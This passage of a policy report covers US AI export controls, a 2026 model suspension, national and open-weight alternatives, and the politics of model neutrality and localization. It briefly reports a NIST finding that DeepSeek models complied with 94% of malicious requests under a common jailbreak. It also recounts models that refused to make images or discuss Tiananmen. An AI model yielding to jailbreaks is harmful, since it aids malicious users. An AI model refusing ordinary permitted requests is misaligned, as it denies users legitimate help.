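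Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The British government asked for an exemption and learned there was "zero chance" of one, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (Human Events, 2026), which relays a New York Post report, quotes an American official calling the idea of exempting another country "completely illogical". Leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, then discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026). But the first organizations to get Mythos back, in late June, were "trusted" American companies, the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

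Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the US government about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). None of these terms protects foreign customers from another shutdown.

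For a buyer, how quickly the order came matters more than how long it lasted. The government acted three days after the launch, gave no notice and refused a close ally. The published rules would not have prepared a foreign ministry for the order because, as Wiley's lawyers note, the bureau had long held that using software remotely on an American server was not an export if the user could not download it. A data center in the buyer's own country would not have helped, since the order applied to foreign users wherever they were. During the shutdown, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, called for a strategy to keep allies on board and maintain trust in American AI in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

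The episode can also be read in a more reassuring way. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available throughout. A hospital that could switch to an older Claude model would have lost some quality but kept its service. The order singled out no country, and there is no sign that Washington was using it to extract a concession from a foreign government. The case proves that access can end suddenly, but it is weaker evidence that the United States would cut off a partner to put pressure on it.

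### Would a national model be safer?

A national model protects a country from an order like this one, because its government can keep the weights. But the country still needs imported chips, which are expensive. Commerce values the chips in the Qatar deal at tens of billions of dollars. If that means at least $20 billion for 300,000 chips, each costs at least about $67,000. At that price, 10,000 chips for a national project would cost more than $650 million, not counting buildings, electricity or engineers. The country would also have to keep spending on new models, because old ones soon fall behind.

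Open-weight models are a cheaper way to get much of the same protection, because no company can take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded. The ministry can keep using it even if the maker stops publishing new versions. Chavez notes that these models could reduce the effect of American restrictions on frontier models. However, they are usually somewhat less capable, and the ministry needs staff who can run the model and fix its faults.

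The following table compares how four arrangements would probably hold up against two American decisions.

| How the country gets its AI | The US orders a company to withdraw its model | The US refuses licenses for more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American model over the internet | Loses the model | Little direct effect |
| Closed American model in a local data center run by an American company | Loses the model, but the building and chips remain | Existing service continues, expansion stalls |
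| Open-weight model on the country's own machines | Keeps the model | Existing service continues, expansion stalls |
| National model on the country's own machines | Keeps the model | Existing service continues, training a larger successor becomes difficult |

The second column supports the critics, and the third supports Kratsios's doubts about self-sufficiency. A country with its own model still needs American chips to keep up, unless it can buy good enough ones elsewhere. It now risks gradual decline instead of sudden loss, which at least gives its government time to respond.

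A country can also gain security by making something the United States needs. Chavez points to Pax Silica, a US-led declaration among countries that supply different parts of the AI industry, from minerals to chips. A country that produces an essential part has some bargaining power if Washington threatens to restrict the rest. But few governments can do this, because the industries required take decades to build.

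### India's mixed approach

India combines American technology with national programs. In March 2024, its cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees (then about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, a small fraction of what Qatar's chips will cost. The mission collects Indian datasets on a platform called AIKosha, gives researchers and companies subsidized computing power from several providers, and funds language models from BharatGen and Sarvam AI.

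American companies remain deeply involved in India. American chips and software tools are central to both public and private projects, Chavez writes, and the large American cloud companies run data centers across the country. OpenAI has an agreement with Tata. But the Indian government has gained a say over who gets the subsidized computing power, on what terms and for what purpose. Indian officials say openly that they want to depend less on foreign AI infrastructure.

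Brookings calls India's strategy pragmatic and effective because it focuses on public services and the country's 22 languages instead of an entirely independent stack. During a shutdown like the one in June, services that use Sarvam's models could keep running while users of the suspended American models looked for a replacement. A halt in chip exports would hurt India much more. India is not among the five countries in the November rule, but the commerce secretary could add it.

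India can take this approach partly because it has a huge market, many engineers and several cloud companies competing for its business. Malta or Estonia could not pay for the same range of programs. A small country could still copy the cheapest parts by keeping its most sensitive records with a domestic operator, having an open-weight model ready as a backup, and asking for exit terms before it signs.

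## Whose values do the exported models carry?

American companies largely decide for themselves how the models they export answer political and moral questions. The US government has a rule against ideological bias, but it covers only the models its own agencies buy. OpenAI limits how far foreign governments may adapt ChatGPT, but its rules protect the general public better than they protect civil servants or students.

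A developer can influence a model's answers at several points. It chooses the text the model learns from, then trains the model further on examples of good and bad answers. It can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before a conversation and users normally don't see.

### The order on "woke AI"

On the day he signed the export order, President Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He argues in it that developers can build "ideological biases or social agendas" into a model, which then gives less accurate answers. His main target is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a set of ideas and policies about the fair treatment of different groups. He gives three examples, without naming the models:

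- One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. This matches a well-known failure of Google's Gemini in 2024.
- Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for other races.
- A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

Federal agencies may therefore buy only language models that follow two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

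That exception lets a vendor comply through disclosure, for example by showing the agency the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results. The vendor should not normally have to reveal the weights. If the vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned this into agency instructions in December 2025. An agency must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. If the planned use warrants it, the agency can ask for more, such as results from tests that compare how a model answers paired political questions. The guidance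 sets no passing score. It exempts national security systems and, for the most part, free open-source models, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May.

### Can a model be neutral?

Critics of such rules say that deciding what counts as ideology is itself a political judgment. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as components of DEI, but researchers also study both and disagree about the evidence. A model that summarizes studies of racial discrimination in hiring could pass the first test and still look suspicious to an official applying the second.

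The government's own choices add to the doubt. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, reports that the AI Action Plan proposes removing references to misinformation, climate change and DEI from federal guidance on AI risks. Leaving a subject out of official guidance is also a judgment about what matters. When the budget office restated the neutrality principle, it dropped the order's phrase "such as DEI", which makes the principle sound more even-handed. A later president could keep the same two principles and apply them to different ideas.

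In the order's defense, the government is acting as a customer. Trump writes that it should be "hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market, and a customer may reasonably refuse a product that gets historical facts wrong. Disclosure also doesn't require agreement on what "neutral" means, since an official who can read a vendor's instructions can judge them herself.

This works well for a system prompt, which is plain text, but less well for training, because nobody can determine a model's leanings by inspecting its weights, and vendors may avoid whatever they think the current administration dislikes.

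### Does the rule apply to exports?

Executive Order 14319 covers only federal purchasing, and Executive Order 14320, the export order, sets no neutrality test. The April 2026 call for proposals bases a model's eligibility on who owns it and who deploys it. A ministry in Kenya that buys an American package therefore gets no promise from the US government that the model is unbiased. The ministry can also ask for a model that a US agency could not buy.

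The order could still affect foreign buyers indirectly, because the same companies sell to them and to US agencies. Training a separate large model for each market would cost too much, so a change made for US agencies may reach everyone. But companies can adjust a finished model's behavior cheaply, and US agencies mostly ask for documents, so this effect is probably weak.

The Office of Management and Budget lets agencies ask whether a vendor has modified a model to comply with another government's regulations. A company that adapts its model to Emirati or European law might have to explain the changes to an American agency, which may give it a reason to keep the local version separate.

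The White House's broader aims for exports do involve values. The Action Plan calls for AI systems built with free speech in mind, and the White House wants leading open models "founded on American values". Executive Order 14320 also aims for other countries to adopt American "governance models", meaning ways of governing AI. Exporters don't have to prove that their products meet any of these aims.

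### Testing Chinese models for party narratives

The Action Plan also told the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. A center within the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took on the work. Its first published evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). When asked politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models, NIST reported. DeepSeek's most secure model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

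The center later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. NIST reports a score of about 26% for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. A model can answer the same question differently in different languages, so a government should look for the score in its own language.

The results support the American argument that a Chinese model can bring Chinese censorship with it. But the fourfold difference is a ratio, so a buyer can't infer from it how often an ordinary user would get such an answer. The test also looked for only one government's narratives, so it can't be used to judge whether American models favor Washington's view of Latin American history, which a Brazilian official might want to know. The Commerce Department, which oversees the testing center, also promotes the American competitors.

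Further training can remove some of the censorship. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China.

### Which countries' values do American models reflect?

Researchers have tried to measure models' values by giving them the questions that pollsters ask people around the world. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers with national survey data. All five gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models to answer like a person from a particular country, which brought the three newest models' answers closer to the local survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories.

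The instruction didn't help for the remaining countries. A model that can imitate an average survey respondent also may not give suitable advice to a Nigerian widow about an inheritance dispute.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that such surveys measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they found that small changes in how they presented the questions could alter the results considerably. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others, and it behaved erratically when told to take a particular culture's perspective.

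Both studies used models that are now old, so their figures may not hold for current ones. Together they suggest that a buyer would do better to test a model on the questions its citizens are likely to ask, in their languages, than to rely on a single ranking or a one-line instruction to "answer as a Kenyan would".

### OpenAI's rules for local versions

OpenAI has promised to adapt ChatGPT to each partner country and to spread "democratic AI". In its launch post for OpenAI for Countries, it defined democratic AI as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were letting people choose how they use and direct AI, preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and ensuring free competition. The definition concerns how people develop and use AI, so it doesn't require a partner country to hold elections.

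In February 2026, OpenAI published its rules for localization in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. Localization means adapting a shared model to a country's language, laws and customs. Under the rules, localizing the public version of ChatGPT may change its language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law forces ChatGPT to leave information out, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT must also identify anything added.

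A country's law is therefore an exception to the rule on facts. If a country bans criticism of its ruler, ChatGPT can leave the criticism out and tell the user it has done so, so the user knows to look elsewhere.

The rules are based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one of its examples, which closely resembles Trump's third complaint, the model should answer "Yes" when asked whether misgendering one person would be acceptable to stop a nuclear war. In another, refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre counts as a violation.

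OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has models present the main views fairly by default on matters where people reasonably disagree, but it lets developers override this. For instance, a developer can tell a model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and it accepts that deciding what is "helpful and safe" is "inherently value-laden".

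How much protection users get therefore depends on which product they use:

| Product | Who can change its political viewpoint | Are users told? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for the public | The user, by asking; a government only through its laws | Yes |
| ChatGPT for an organization, such as a ministry | The organization, within OpenAI's red lines | OpenAI encourages it |
| A service that someone else builds on OpenAI's models | The developer, within OpenAI's red lines | OpenAI encourages it |
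| OpenAI's open-weight models | Whoever runs the model | Up to whoever runs it |

The red lines apply to every product OpenAI hosts. They forbid using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or for eroding "participation in civic processes".

OpenAI replaced this version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organized around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The basis of the localization rules is still in place. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines unchanged. Objectivity is still the default, and users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*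 (2026). The model should not simply assume that users want to hear their own opinions. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

In February 2026, as part of Estonia's ChatGPT Edu agreement, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students that uses the national curriculum and local teaching methods. Adapting the model to Estonia's chemistry curriculum makes it more useful and is unlikely to cause much political dispute. History is more sensitive because a history curriculum also reflects a country's view of its past. A school subscription seems to belong in the table's second row, so students may have weaker guarantees than they get from the public ChatGPT.

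On the day OpenAI published its localization rules, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI and G42 were planning a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). They planned to train ChatGPT further so that it would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, and it might also have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. This is a single anonymous account, and the details were still under discussion. OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the country, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer.

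Little is publicly known about how either version has developed since. OpenAI's November agreements in Abu Dhabi cover public services, but it is unclear whether the government version is in use.

Suppose an Emirati civil servant wants to know what critics think of a new press law. On the public ChatGPT at home, she gets either a balanced answer or a notice that part of the answer was removed for legal reasons. The government version at work could give her only the official view, and OpenAI's published rules would not clearly require a notice. An American civil servant would be better protected because, under Executive Order 14319, he must be able to find out about any ideological judgment that the developer deliberately built in.

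### Is it still "democratic AI"?

The UAE is a monarchy that restricts speech, and the head of G42 is also the country's national security adviser. Critics can reasonably ask how a chatbot that follows the monarchy's line would fit a definition that includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. OpenAI also has money at stake because MGX, an Emirati fund that G42 backs, invested in the company in October 2025, according to Albergotti.

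OpenAI answers that the red lines apply in every country and that people can always use the more transparent public version. The autocratic alternative that Lehane warned of is also, in practice, mostly Chinese models. This is a fair argument for selling the public version, because an Emirati student who is told that a passage is missing is better off than one whose chatbot silently changes the subject.

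That argument is weaker for the government version, because civil servants may not be free to choose another tool at work. If they use the model to draft letters and public information, its slant will also reach people who never opened ChatGPT. OpenAI bans manipulation everywhere, but it hasn't said when a government's political line becomes manipulation.

Albergotti doubts that governments can control these models closely. The models' answers vary, users can find ways around the restrictions, and dissidents can run open-source models on their own devices. These workarounds may help a determined dissident, but most people will probably use whatever model their school or employer provides. Independent testers could find out whether the Emirati version gives the same facts as the public one by asking it political questions in Arabic and publishing the results. OpenAI's localization rules don't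 require such a test.
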